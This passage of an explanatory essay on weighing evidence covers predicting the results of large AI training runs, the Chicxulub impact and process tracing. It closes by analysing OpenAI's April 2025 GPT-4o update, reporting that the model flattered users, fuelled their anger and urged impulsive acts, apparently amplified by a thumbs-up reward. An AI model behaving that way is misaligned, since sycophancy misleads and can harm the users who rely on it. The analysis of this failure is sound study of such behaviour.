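The run-to-run deviation is uncertain too. If the developer estimated the value of 3 from five seeds, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.6, and the estimate for the recipe could be anywhere from 76.3 down to 71.4. Ten seeds would narrow the interval to between 2.1 and 5.5. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* warns that runs trained on the same stream of data may have related errors, in which case they contain less information than the same number of independent runs.

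The classic example is the statistician Donald Rubin's 1981 analysis of coaching for a university entrance test at eight American schools. Each school had run its own experiment, and Rubin estimated each school's effect partly from the results of the other seven. He could treat the schools as exchangeable, but a small model and a large one are not, so the developer has to allow for scale first and then assume that runs of every size depart from their expected results in similar ways. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) applies a related two-level model to the training curves of language models.

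### Predicting the loss of a large run

The prediction in the first layer usually comes from a scaling law, a curve fitted to small runs and extended to the size of the large one. A common form is

loss = floor + A ÷ C^α

where C is the amount of computation, the floor is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and A and α are constants estimated from the small runs.

Extrapolating from small training runs can work well even when the large run uses far more computation. König and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model, now an old one, from runs that used 1,000 times less computation.

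However, a small error in α causes a larger error in the predicted loss the further the prediction extends beyond the small runs. Suppose the largest small run has a loss 0.5 above the floor, and α is 0.05 give or take 0.01. For a run with ten times the computation, the predicted loss is 0.45 above the floor, give or take 0.01. With 1,000 times the computation, it is 0.35 above the floor, give or take about 0.025, which is three times the deviation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the floor widens the range further. When Kim and colleagues used their curve to estimate the lowest loss that larger models could reach, the estimate varied by up to 0.02 across three seeds.

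The small runs can also mislead when their settings are poor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With only 4 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings suit them. The share of settings that came within a fixed distance of the best loss was 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Repeating badly tuned small runs with more seeds makes the estimated curve more precise but does not correct the error caused by poor tuning.

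Developers can check a scaling law by leaving out the largest of their small runs and predicting it from the others. If that run used ten times the computation of the next largest, an accurate prediction supports extrapolating by a factor of ten, but the frontier run may require extrapolating much further. König and colleagues stress that small runs alone can't establish whether their results apply at a larger scale, so someone has to train a larger model to find out.

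### When the data or the test changes

Scaling laws also transfer less reliably than DeepSeek's success suggests. König and colleagues report several studies in which a law held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), for example, reports that a model trained only on C4, a collection of web text, still improved predictably at general question answering, but its scores on code and mathematics fell back towards chance. If a developer adds a source of data to the frontier run that was absent from the small runs, a scaling law fitted to the small runs may not hold for the frontier run.

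Test scores are harder to predict than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Some scores stay near chance in small models and rise only beyond a certain size, so a curve fitted to the small models does not predict the rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by giving small models extra information about the task, so that their scores show a trend that can be extrapolated. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse which of two training datasets appears better for a given task.

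These are reasons to increase the 4 in the worked example. A developer might use a small value for the loss when the recipe is unchanged, and a much larger one for a test score after changing the data.

### Two clusters of outcomes

The worked example also assumes that the results of runs follow a bell curve around their expected value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where they form two separate clusters instead.

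Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and replaced part of the last layers with random weights. They then trained each model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, the models split into two groups. One stayed near zero because it couldn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level at 10 per cent.

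The two clusters were still present when the researchers measured the loss, which changes smoothly, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Measuring the loss matters because scoring answers as simply right or wrong can create the illusion of a split.

Suppose half the runs of a recipe score about 2 and the other half about 30 (invented figures). The mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 14, but no run scores near 16. Partial pooling would pull a large run's score of 30 towards 16, although 30 is typical of a successful run. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting the probability that a run succeeds separately from the score of a successful run.

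A developer may not notice the second cluster. If 10 per cent of runs fail, five runs with different seeds will all succeed 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and their standard deviation will then be misleadingly small.

The Qwen experiment replaced the last layers instead of training from scratch, so it doesn't show how often whole pretraining runs split. The researchers saw the same clusters in hundreds of small models trained from scratch to add long numbers, but that is an artificial task. There is other evidence that whole runs can split. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), four runs used training data with added noise and differed only in seed. Two of them diverged, meaning that their loss rose and stayed high. Larger models were more sensitive to the noise. With clean data, none of 20 seeds diverged at any size tested.

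### A test of alignment training at larger scale

The main concern with a frontier model may be how it behaves, rather than its loss or test scores. In 2026 Tice and colleagues reported that models trained on stories of misbehaving AI systems misbehaved more, and that models trained on stories of well-behaved systems misbehaved less. They added these stories in pretraining and in midtraining, an extra stage after most of pretraining. They did not test whether the effect holds in frontier models or survives the later training that teaches a model to reason.

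OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test from March 2026 on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

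On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the order Tice and colleagues would predict, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the first two models behaved about equally well overall, and at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the model trained on stories of misbehaviour behaved better than the one trained on good examples. When the models carried out tasks as agents with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

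This is good evidence against assuming that the original effect will hold in a larger model with a full training pipeline. It is weaker evidence about why the effect faded, because OpenAI changed the later training as well as the model. OpenAI also notes that a different mixture of documents or an earlier start might have worked better. It trained only one model per condition, so some of the odder results may be due to chance. If the run-to-run standard deviation in one of these behaviours is 3 points, two models trained the same way will typically differ by about 4 (3 × √2).

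### Learning from thousands of earlier runs

A developer can also pool a run with earlier runs of many other recipes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested this on 682 real training runs. Each forecaster got the first 20 per cent of a run, and most also got its settings, description and code. The forecaster then had to predict the rest of the curve. The researchers measured its skill as

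skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ error from repeating the last observed value)

On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, barely ahead of the best curve-fitting method at 0.62. Reinforcement learning was much harder to predict because rewards are noisy. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, reached 0.43 there, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting method. About a third of that lead came from reading what the experiment was about.

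The researchers also trained smaller models on the records of earlier runs. With 8,727 runs, a 9-billion-parameter model matched the best language model on loss curves. On reinforcement learning, its skill fell from −0.08 after training on 918 runs to −0.64 after training on 8,727, which means its error was 64 per cent larger than the error from repeating the last value. Adding descriptions of the experiments made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. Many of the added runs were pretraining runs, and their smooth curves are probably a poor guide to noisy rewards. A later version trained on a similar number of runs had a skill of 0.22 on reinforcement learning, measured on a separate set of runs, so training on more runs does not always reduce skill.

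None of the monitors was good at warning of failure. The researchers let each one raise a false alarm on one healthy run in five, and the best caught 41 per cent of the failing runs. That excludes a monitor that tracked the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of the failures.

Choosing a few closely related runs worked better than training on everything. For each of about 125 runs, the researchers searched a database for the three earlier runs with the most similar settings and showed their complete curves to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. This reduced the error by about 10 per cent with 17 runs in the database, which could have been chance, and by 39 per cent with 1,726. The model saw three earlier runs in both cases, but the larger database contained closer matches. A developer with a long history of small runs should therefore give most weight to the few that resemble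 the frontier run in data, settings and stage of training.

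## The Chicxulub impact: agreement among independent traces

Geologists who want to know what killed the dinosaurs have very few similar cases to pool. Abundant fossils go back about 570 million years and record five great extinctions. The latest, at the end of the Cretaceous period 66 million years ago (65 million in older papers), killed off about half the genera then alive. Nobody can rerun it, but whatever happened left several kinds of physical traces in the rocks, and geologists can check whether those traces agree.

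### A clay layer with too much iridium

In parts of Italy, a layer of clay about a centimetre thick separates the last Cretaceous limestone from the first limestone of the next period. Walter Alvarez, a geologist at Berkeley, had been dating these rocks, and his father Luis, a physicist, wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle. According to LBL (1979), a Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory publication, Luis suggested estimating the time from the amount of iridium in the clay. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank into the core with the planet's iron, but meteorite dust steadily adds a little more. Clay that settled slowly should therefore contain more iridium than clay that settled quickly.

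In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) measured 28 elements in 12 Italian samples. Twenty-seven of them varied in much the same way from sample to sample, but iridium rose about 30-fold at the boundary. Iridium was also about 160 times the background level in the boundary clay of a Danish sea cliff, and about 20 times in New Zealand.

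They tried several more ordinary explanations before proposing an asteroid. Two clay layers slightly lower in the Italian rock had no detectable iridium, which counted against the idea that clay collects it. The sea also held too little. A column of water 100 metres deep, roughly the most the ancient Danish sea could have had, would hold at most 4 billionths of a gram above each square centimetre, whereas a one-centimetre layer of the Danish clay would hold 72 billionths. If the iridium had come from ordinary crustal rock, the clay would have contained much more of the other 27 elements. They couldn't rule out that currents had carried off the clay for a long time and left the meteorite dust behind, but the currents would have needed exactly the right speed in both Italy and Denmark at the time of the extinction, and at none of the other times they sampled.

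A nearby supernova, or exploding star, was a more serious candidate, and they tested it in two ways. A supernova should have delivered about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand of iridium, and roughly half of that plutonium would still be in the clay. They found none, although their method could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. They also measured the ratio of iridium's two stable isotopes, which in a single supernova can differ from the solar system's average by up to a factor of two. The ratio in the clay matched that of ordinary iridium to within 1.5 per cent. The first test wasn't conclusive, because seawater chemistry might have removed the plutonium, but it would hardly have changed the isotope ratio.

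That left a source inside the solar system. Alvarez and colleagues proposed an asteroid about 10 kilometres across, and four separate estimates of its diameter fell between 6 and 14 kilometres. Dust from the impact would have blocked sunlight for several years, stopping photosynthesis and causing most food chains to collapse.

### Volcanoes or an asteroid

Volcanologists soon offered a rival explanation. The Earth's mantle contains more iridium than the crust, and eruptions bring mantle material to the surface. Their candidate was the Deccan Traps, a vast region of lava flows in west central India of about the right age. The philosopher Carol Cleland recounts the dispute in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013).

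Both hypotheses therefore predicted extra iridium, but the volcanic one fit the measurements less well. Alvarez and colleagues had pointed out that rock from the upper mantle contains less than 20 parts per billion. The Danish clay contained 29, so something would have had to concentrate the volcanic iridium further. Later fieldwork also weakened the claim that eruptions could produce a worldwide iridium layer.

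In 1981, researchers reported tiny glassy droplets in the boundary layer. An impact should melt rock and scatter droplets of it over great distances. Volcanoes also make glass, so droplets alone are weaker evidence for an impact over volcanism.

Shocked quartz, reported in 1984, was much stronger evidence. Its grains have intersecting sets of parallel fractures that take enormous pressure to form. Geologists knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. An impact should scatter them widely, while volcanism would explain them only if massive eruptions could also fracture quartz this way, which some geologists suggested but fieldwork didn't support. Most geologists accepted the impact once they had both the iridium and the quartz, before anyone had identified a crater.

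Researchers identified the Chicxulub crater in 1991. It straddles the coast of Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, and Cleland gave its width as 200 to 300 kilometres in an earlier paper, *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002). The impact hypothesis predicted a crater of the same age as the clay, if it had survived, whereas such a crater would be a coincidence if volcanism were the cause.

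The more precisely geologists can date the crater and the extinction, the stronger the evidence from a match in age. Alvarez and colleagues estimated that asteroids of this size strike about as often as major extinctions occur, which is five times in 570 million years, or once every 114 million. The chance that an unrelated impact fell within a million years of the extinction, before or after, is therefore about 2 in 114, or 1.8 per cent. If the dates agree to within 100,000 years, the chance falls to 0.18 per cent, which makes the match ten times stronger as evidence.

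Thirty years later, Goderis, Sato and colleagues (2021) reported evidence that the crater and the worldwide iridium layer came from the same event. In *Globally distributed iridium layer preserved within the Chicxulub impact structure*, they examined a core drilled from the crater's peak ring, a circle of raised rock inside its rim, and found extra iridium there too. The fine meteorite material was most concentrated in sediment that had settled after the impact, just below the first limestone of the next period, where slowly falling dust should have ended up. If the worldwide layer had come from a much later event, volcanic or otherwise, ordinary sediment should separate it from the crater's debris. If it had come from an earlier event, there would be no reason to expect it on top of that debris.

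Four independent laboratories made the measurements. Their agreement makes a laboratory error unlikely, but their results don't count as four independent traces of the impact because all four laboratories measured the same core, just as WMAP and Planck measured the same sky.

### Did the impact cause the extinction?

The iridium and quartz did not convince most palaeontologists that the impact had caused the extinction. For the impact to be the cause, the species had to have vanished suddenly and all over the world, but the fossil record couldn't distinguish extinctions within a few years from extinctions spread over 10,000 years, or perhaps even 500,000. Some fossils suggested that the losses were well under way before the asteroid hit.

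The palaeontologist Peter Ward studied ammonites, extinct sea animals with coiled shells. On the Spanish coast of the Bay of Biscay, the last one he found was 10 metres below the boundary, which suggested that they had died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. But a short way up the coast in France, he found plenty within a metre of the boundary. Ward concluded that the Spanish ammonites had suffered a local crisis while others survived nearby.

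Finding ammonites near the boundary is much better evidence of when they died out than failing to find them. If a species leaves an average of one fossil for every 5 metres of rock, its highest fossil will be, on average, about 5 metres below the level where it died out, even if the whole species died in a day.

Fossil pollen and spores are another sign of sudden destruction. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant right up to the boundary, but fern spores dominate above it. Ferns quickly colonise devastated land, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980. The change is good evidence that something devastated the vegetation, but Mount St Helens shows that a volcano can do this as well as an impact.

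The best evidence that the Deccan eruptions caused the extinction is their huge scale, their age and the signs of decline before the impact. The losses should be spread out over the eruptions if these were the main cause, but concentrated at the clay layer if the impact was. Better fossil records moved most palaeontologists towards the impact hypothesis, and in 2010 a review by 32 scientists concluded that it was still the best explanation of all the evidence, as Cleland reports.

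That conclusion doesn't rule out a contribution from the volcanoes. Earlier eruptions could have weakened species that would otherwise have survived the impact, in which case the impact was necessary for their extinction but not sufficient. The impact may also have intensified the Deccan eruptions through seismic waves, according to arguments mentioned by Paul (2021) in a mailing-list post about the iridium in the crater. If it did, some of the volcanic damage was an indirect effect of the asteroid, and only the rest counts as a rival cause. So we can be much more confident that an impact happened than we can be in any estimate of its share in the extinction.

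### Why the past leaves so many clues

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher and scientist, called this agreement between different kinds of evidence consilience. He thought an explanation especially credible if it was devised for one class of facts and then also accounted for another. The asteroid impact is a good example, since Alvarez and colleagues proposed it to explain unusually high levels of the metal iridium, and it later explained fractured quartz.

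Cleland argues that investigators can expect to find such agreement because an event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to infer it, but is rarely enough on its own to guarantee what follows. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, it scatters dozens of pieces of glass, and anyone who finds a few of them can work out what happened. Predicting a fire from a short circuit is harder, because the house won't burn down unless there is also something flammable nearby and no sprinkler.

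For this reason, Cleland says, historical scientists propose several rival explanations and then search for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains better than the others. Whether a trace is a smoking gun depends on which rivals are being compared. An asteroid or volcanoes explained the iridium better than climate change or disease did, but scientists needed the quartz to tell the asteroid from the volcanoes.

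Cleland also claims that the iridium is irrelevant to whether a disease killed the dinosaurs, because an epidemic could have happened shortly before or after an impact. In her view, scientists dropped the disease hypothesis only because other hypotheses explained more. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, instead compares probabilities: the iridium is more probable if an asteroid caused the extinction than if a pandemic did. Turner's approach is more convincing here, because if disease was the cause, a very rare impact must have coincided with the extinction by chance. The probability of that is below 2 per cent, by the calculation above.

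Turner objects more generally that geological processes often degrade or destroy the traces a hypothesis predicts. Cleland accepts that some traces may be impossible for anyone to decode and says Lewis's claim requires only that they exist, but this is little help to a geologist. Cleland herself mentions that good continuous exposures of rock are scarce for the much older Permian extinction.

When traces of an event are often destroyed, failing to find one is only weak evidence that the event didn't happen, but finding one can still be strong evidence that it did. Suppose that if a large asteroid struck at the time of the extinction, there is a 30 per cent chance that its crater survived and someone finds it. (Most asteroids land in the sea, where the ocean floor eventually sinks back into the mantle.) Suppose too that without such an impact, the chance of finding a crater of the right size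 and age is 0.3 per cent. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.003, or 100, in favour of the impact. Failing to find one has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.997, or about 0.7, which is very weak evidence against it.

Some historical questions have no smoking gun. Turner's example is the tendency of animals to be smaller just after mass extinctions, a pattern that no single fossil could establish. The philosopher Adrian Currie adds in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back* (2020) that progress depends on how scientists generate and look after their data, as well as on which traces survive. The iridium in the Italian clay, for example, had survived but could not serve as evidence until someone measured it.

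### Testing past events against one another

Currie argues in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* that consilience and the smoking gun both put too much emphasis on traces that exist today. Researchers also test hypotheses about past events by checking whether the hypotheses are compatible with each other, which he calls coherence.

According to one hypothesis, the whole Earth froze over about 590 million years ago. Some 50 million years later, animal life diversified rapidly in the Cambrian explosion. The ancestors of those animals must have survived the ice, which suggests that the freeze was incomplete. The ice may also help explain the explosion, if it isolated groups of simple animals that then evolved separately.

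His main example is the sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. If they were warm-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts. A 5-ton elephant spends 16 hours a day feeding, and the largest sauropods weighed 50 tons. Long necks would have let them reach plenty of food without moving much, and they saved time by not chewing. Their bones also show that they grew from about 5 kilograms to 50 tons in around 20 years, apparently too fast for a cold-blooded animal. Evidence for either warm blood or a huge appetite therefore supports the other.

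This kind of reasoning can easily become circular. If the only reason to believe in the appetite is that warm-blooded animals need one, the appetite can't also be evidence for warm blood. The argument needs separate evidence about feeding, and Currie describes some, including experiments that fermented modern relatives of Jurassic plants to see how nutritious they were.

### When agreement counts

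Counting the same evidence twice is also the main danger when investigators combine traces. The correct rule is

combined ratio = ratio for the first trace × ratio for the second, given the first × ratio for the third, given the first two

Suppose each of three traces has a 90 per cent chance of being found after an impact and a 9 per cent chance after volcanism (these figures are invented). Each trace alone has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of an impact. If the traces are independent under both hypotheses, meaning that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another, the combined ratio is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000.

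But perhaps an unusual type of eruption tends to produce all three. Finding the first trace would then make an eruption of that type more plausible, and each of the others might have a 45 per cent chance under volcanism. The second and third traces would add only a factor of 2 each, so the combined ratio would be 10 × 2 × 2, or 40. If someone started with odds of 100 to 1 against an impact, a ratio of 1,000 would make an impact ten times as probable as volcanism, but a ratio of 40 would leave volcanism 2.5 times as probable as an impact.

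Once iridium has been found in Denmark, shocked quartz adds more evidence for an impact than iridium from New Zealand does. The second iridium site makes local contamination less likely, but an eruption able to spread iridium around the world could have reached both places. Shocked quartz is a sign of pressure rather than chemistry. Even if eruptions could have supplied all the iridium, that gives no reason to expect them to fracture quartz, so the quartz remains almost as strong as evidence for an impact.

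It is tempting to conclude that more varied evidence is always stronger, other things being equal. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it turns out to be false as a general rule. Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time, whatever the truth. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2), or 2.25. Here is what a second positive result does:

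| Source of the two positive results | Combined ratio |
|---|---|
| Two separate instruments | 5.1 |
| One instrument, whose errors are random each time | 7.25 |
| One instrument, whose errors repeat | 2.25 |

If an unreliable instrument's errors are random, two positive results from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the second result is evidence that the instrument works. If an unreliable instrument instead repeats its first answer, a second reading from it adds nothing, and using two instruments is better. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) showed that the thesis holds if unreliable sources are treated as systematically biased in this way, though the result is less simple when sources are only partly independent. *The Variety-of-Evidence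 Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier 2019) then found that the thesis fails in more circumstances than earlier work had suggested, and that it can fail whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable.

In geology, errors that repeat are often a greater worry than random ones. If some volcanic process concentrates iridium in clay, everyone who measures that clay will be misled, no matter how many times they measure it. A different kind of trace is then more useful than another iridium reading, but the number of kinds does not measure how strong the evidence is. The method needs traces that have survived, and investigators who can say how probable each one would be under every serious rival explanation, given the traces already counted.

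## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: process tracing within one case

Geologists chose between an asteroid and volcanoes by looking for traces that one would have left and the other probably wouldn't. Political scientists use a similar method, called process tracing, to explain a single war or law, though many of their traces are records of what people said and did leading up to it. The researcher lists rival explanations for one outcome, works out the steps each would require between cause and outcome, and looks for evidence of those steps.

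An AI developer can use process tracing on a training run that has already happened. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good case because OpenAI withdrew it within days for flattering users and then published two accounts of what went wrong.

### Four tests

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests that come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. They differ in whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive, and in whether passing is enough to confirm it. The paper gives no probabilities, so the ones below are invented. The example hypothesis is that a shop clerk stole money from the safe.

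| Test | Evidence | Probability if the clerk did it | Probability if not | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The clerk was in debt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | The clerk was in town that night | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | Stolen banknotes are in the clerk's flat | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | The safe's camera recorded the clerk's face | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | 0.05 |

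The clerk's debts are weak evidence either way. Being in town is a hoop test. Having been elsewhere would nearly clear the clerk, but having been in town proves little because half the other suspects were there too. Finding the banknotes in the clerk's flat would be strong evidence of guilt, but not finding them would be only weak evidence of innocence, since a careful thief would have hidden them elsewhere. The camera recording would be strong evidence of either guilt or innocence.

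Collier warns against treating the four types of test as rigid. As with the iridium, which type a piece of evidence provides depends largely on the rival hypothesis. If the other suspect is the clerk's flatmate, for example, the banknotes are no longer a smoking gun.

### A Chilean tax reform

Researchers usually apply these tests in words. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman tried using explicit probabilities instead. They returned to a case that Fairfield had already studied through 216 interviews and much archival work.

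In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy for owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5 per cent. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had long defended the subsidy, yet it voted to abolish it. During that year's presidential campaign its candidate, Joaquín Lavín, had blamed the government for Chile's inequality. President Ricardo Lagos replied by challenging the opposition to stop talking and help him abolish the subsidy within 24 hours.

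Fairfield argues that, in a close race about inequality, this appeal to fairness meant that rejecting the reform would have lost the opposition too many votes. The first rival explanation is that Chile's stable institutions encourage parties to cooperate. The second is that parties always move towards what the typical voter wants. The third is that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer cared much, because a 1998 law had closed the subsidy to newcomers and the stock of eligible shares was shrinking.

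Fairfield and Charman assessed six pieces of evidence. Here are the probabilities they gave to three of them:

| Evidence | Fairness appeal | Institutions | Typical voter | Supporters' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier governments had repeatedly dropped the idea because the right resisted | 20% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 10% |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 50% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.05% |
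| A right-wing deputy said his side accepted the reform reluctantly, to protect its candidate | 5% | 0.005% | 0.006% | 0.005% |

The history of resistance favours the appeal over institutions by 1,000 to 1, but over supporters' interests by only 2 to 1. The adviser's remark doesn't distinguish the appeal from the typical-voter theory. Together, these two pieces of evidence favour the appeal over every rival by at least 1,000 to 1, because each is strong where the other is weak. The deputy's admission is a smoking gun. Fairfield and Charman thought such an embarrassing admission was quite unlikely even if the appeal had worked, but about a thousand times less likely otherwise.

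They express these ratios in decibels, the unit of loudness:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Multiplying ratios means adding their weights in decibels, and Fairfield and Charman find small probabilities easier to judge on this scale. They considered a sceptical reader who starts with odds of 100,000 to 1 against the appeal relative to each rival. After all six pieces of evidence, that reader would favour the appeal by about 3 million to 1 over the nearest rival.

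Their treatment of interviews is useful for reading a company's account of its own mistake. The evidence is the fact that a source made a statement, and the researcher asks how probable that statement would be under each hypothesis, given what the source had to gain. Lagos told Fairfield that the subsidy would have survived without his challenge. Her earlier, informal analysis had counted the government's statements as strong support. When they assigned explicit probabilities, they got a ratio of only 10, because politicians like to take credit whether or not they deserve it.

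### Where do the numbers come from?

The obvious objection is that Fairfield and Charman made up the probabilities. They more or less agree, and caution in the main article, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), that probabilities in this kind of research "cannot be unambiguously specified". They also checked whether the order of the evidence affected the final result, which it shouldn't. When they first reversed much of the order, some of their totals changed by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted both sets of numbers until the totals agreed, so the agreement shows that the numbers are consistent but not that they are right.

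Dependence between the traces caused much of the difficulty. A newspaper had reported that Lavín's advisers saw the reform as an electoral trap. If that story was false but had spread among right-wing politicians, the deputy may have been repeating it, and his statement would be weaker evidence than it looks. Fairfield and Charman allowed for the newspaper story by multiplying the probability of the deputy's statement by five under every hypothesis, which leaves its likelihood ratios unchanged. They used a common factor because they saw no reliable way to estimate a separate factor for each hypothesis.

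Their best reply is a sensitivity analysis. Even with most of the strong likelihood ratios made 50 times weaker, the initial odds against the appeal would have to be about 11,000 to 1 for it to be level with its nearest rival. So the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though it does depend on most of the evidence clearly favouring the appeal. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports another reply from the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, that researchers make these judgements anyway and Bayesian analysis makes them visible. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, because a critic who thinks the deputy's statement deserves a ratio of 10 can use that number instead and see how the result changes.

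The list of rivals is a harder problem. Fairfield and Charman assumed that exactly one of their four explanations was true. If someone thought of a fifth that was as plausible beforehand as the appeal and fitted the evidence equally well, the probability of the appeal would fall from nearly 1 to about one half. The ratios between the probabilities of the original four would stay the same, so Fairfield and Charman prefer comparing hypotheses to quoting a final probability.

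Several causes may also have worked together. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorses later work showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman write out each combination of causes as a separate hypothesis. This is sound, but it makes the probabilities harder to judge. An analysis of the GPT-4o update needs this method because OpenAI's own explanation combines several causes.

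### Five days in April

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's second, longer account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

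The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

Before release, the combined model also did generally well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

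On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post didn't mention memory or fresher data. Three days later, OpenAI's broader "early assessment" was that each change in the update may have contributed, and that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that the thumbs-up reward had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

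The programmer Simon Willison found the first account thin but was delighted by the detail in the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The comparison fits the account's timeline and description of the testing better than its explanation of the cause. Engineers can often confirm the cause of an outage by reproducing the fault, but OpenAI didn't report doing that.

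### Testing three explanations

Suppose the flattery had one of three causes. The thumbs-up reward might have been enough by itself. The combination might have been needed, with no single change sufficient. Or memory or fresher data might have been enough without the thumbs-up reward. Here is how the published traces bear on each:

| Trace | Thumbs-up reward alone | Combination | Memory or fresher data alone |
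|---|---|---|---|
| Replies were more balanced after OpenAI restored the old version | Hoop, passed | Hoop, passed | Hoop, passed |
| The update added a thumbs-up reward | Hoop, passed | Hoop, passed | Straw, slightly against |
| Each change looked good separately | Straw, slightly against | Straw, slightly for | Straw, slightly against |
| Users in the trial liked the model | Hoop, passed | Hoop, passed | Straw, neutral |
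| Some experts felt something was off | Straw, neutral | Straw, neutral | Straw, neutral |
| OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy | Straw, slightly for | Straw, neutral | Straw, against memory |

None of these is a smoking gun or a doubly decisive test. Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update, rather than a change in users' expectations, was responsible. But OpenAI removed all the changes at once, so the restoration doesn't show which of them caused the sycophancy.

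How strongly the separate tests support the combination as the cause depends on how well they detected flattery. If they would have caught a flattering model 90 per cent of the time, the probability of finding no flattery is 0.1 if the thumbs-up reward alone was to blame and, ignoring false alarms, 1 if the reward alone was harmless. The likelihood ratio is then 10 in favour of the combination. If the tests would have caught flattery only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

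The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because the combined model also generally did well on the offline tests, even though it flattered people. So the good results for the separate changes are weak evidence that they were harmless.

The users' response does little to distinguish between the explanations either. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should please users, but users may also like flattery that comes from some other change, or like an update because it answers questions better. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but didn't explain how hard it had looked for a broader effect.

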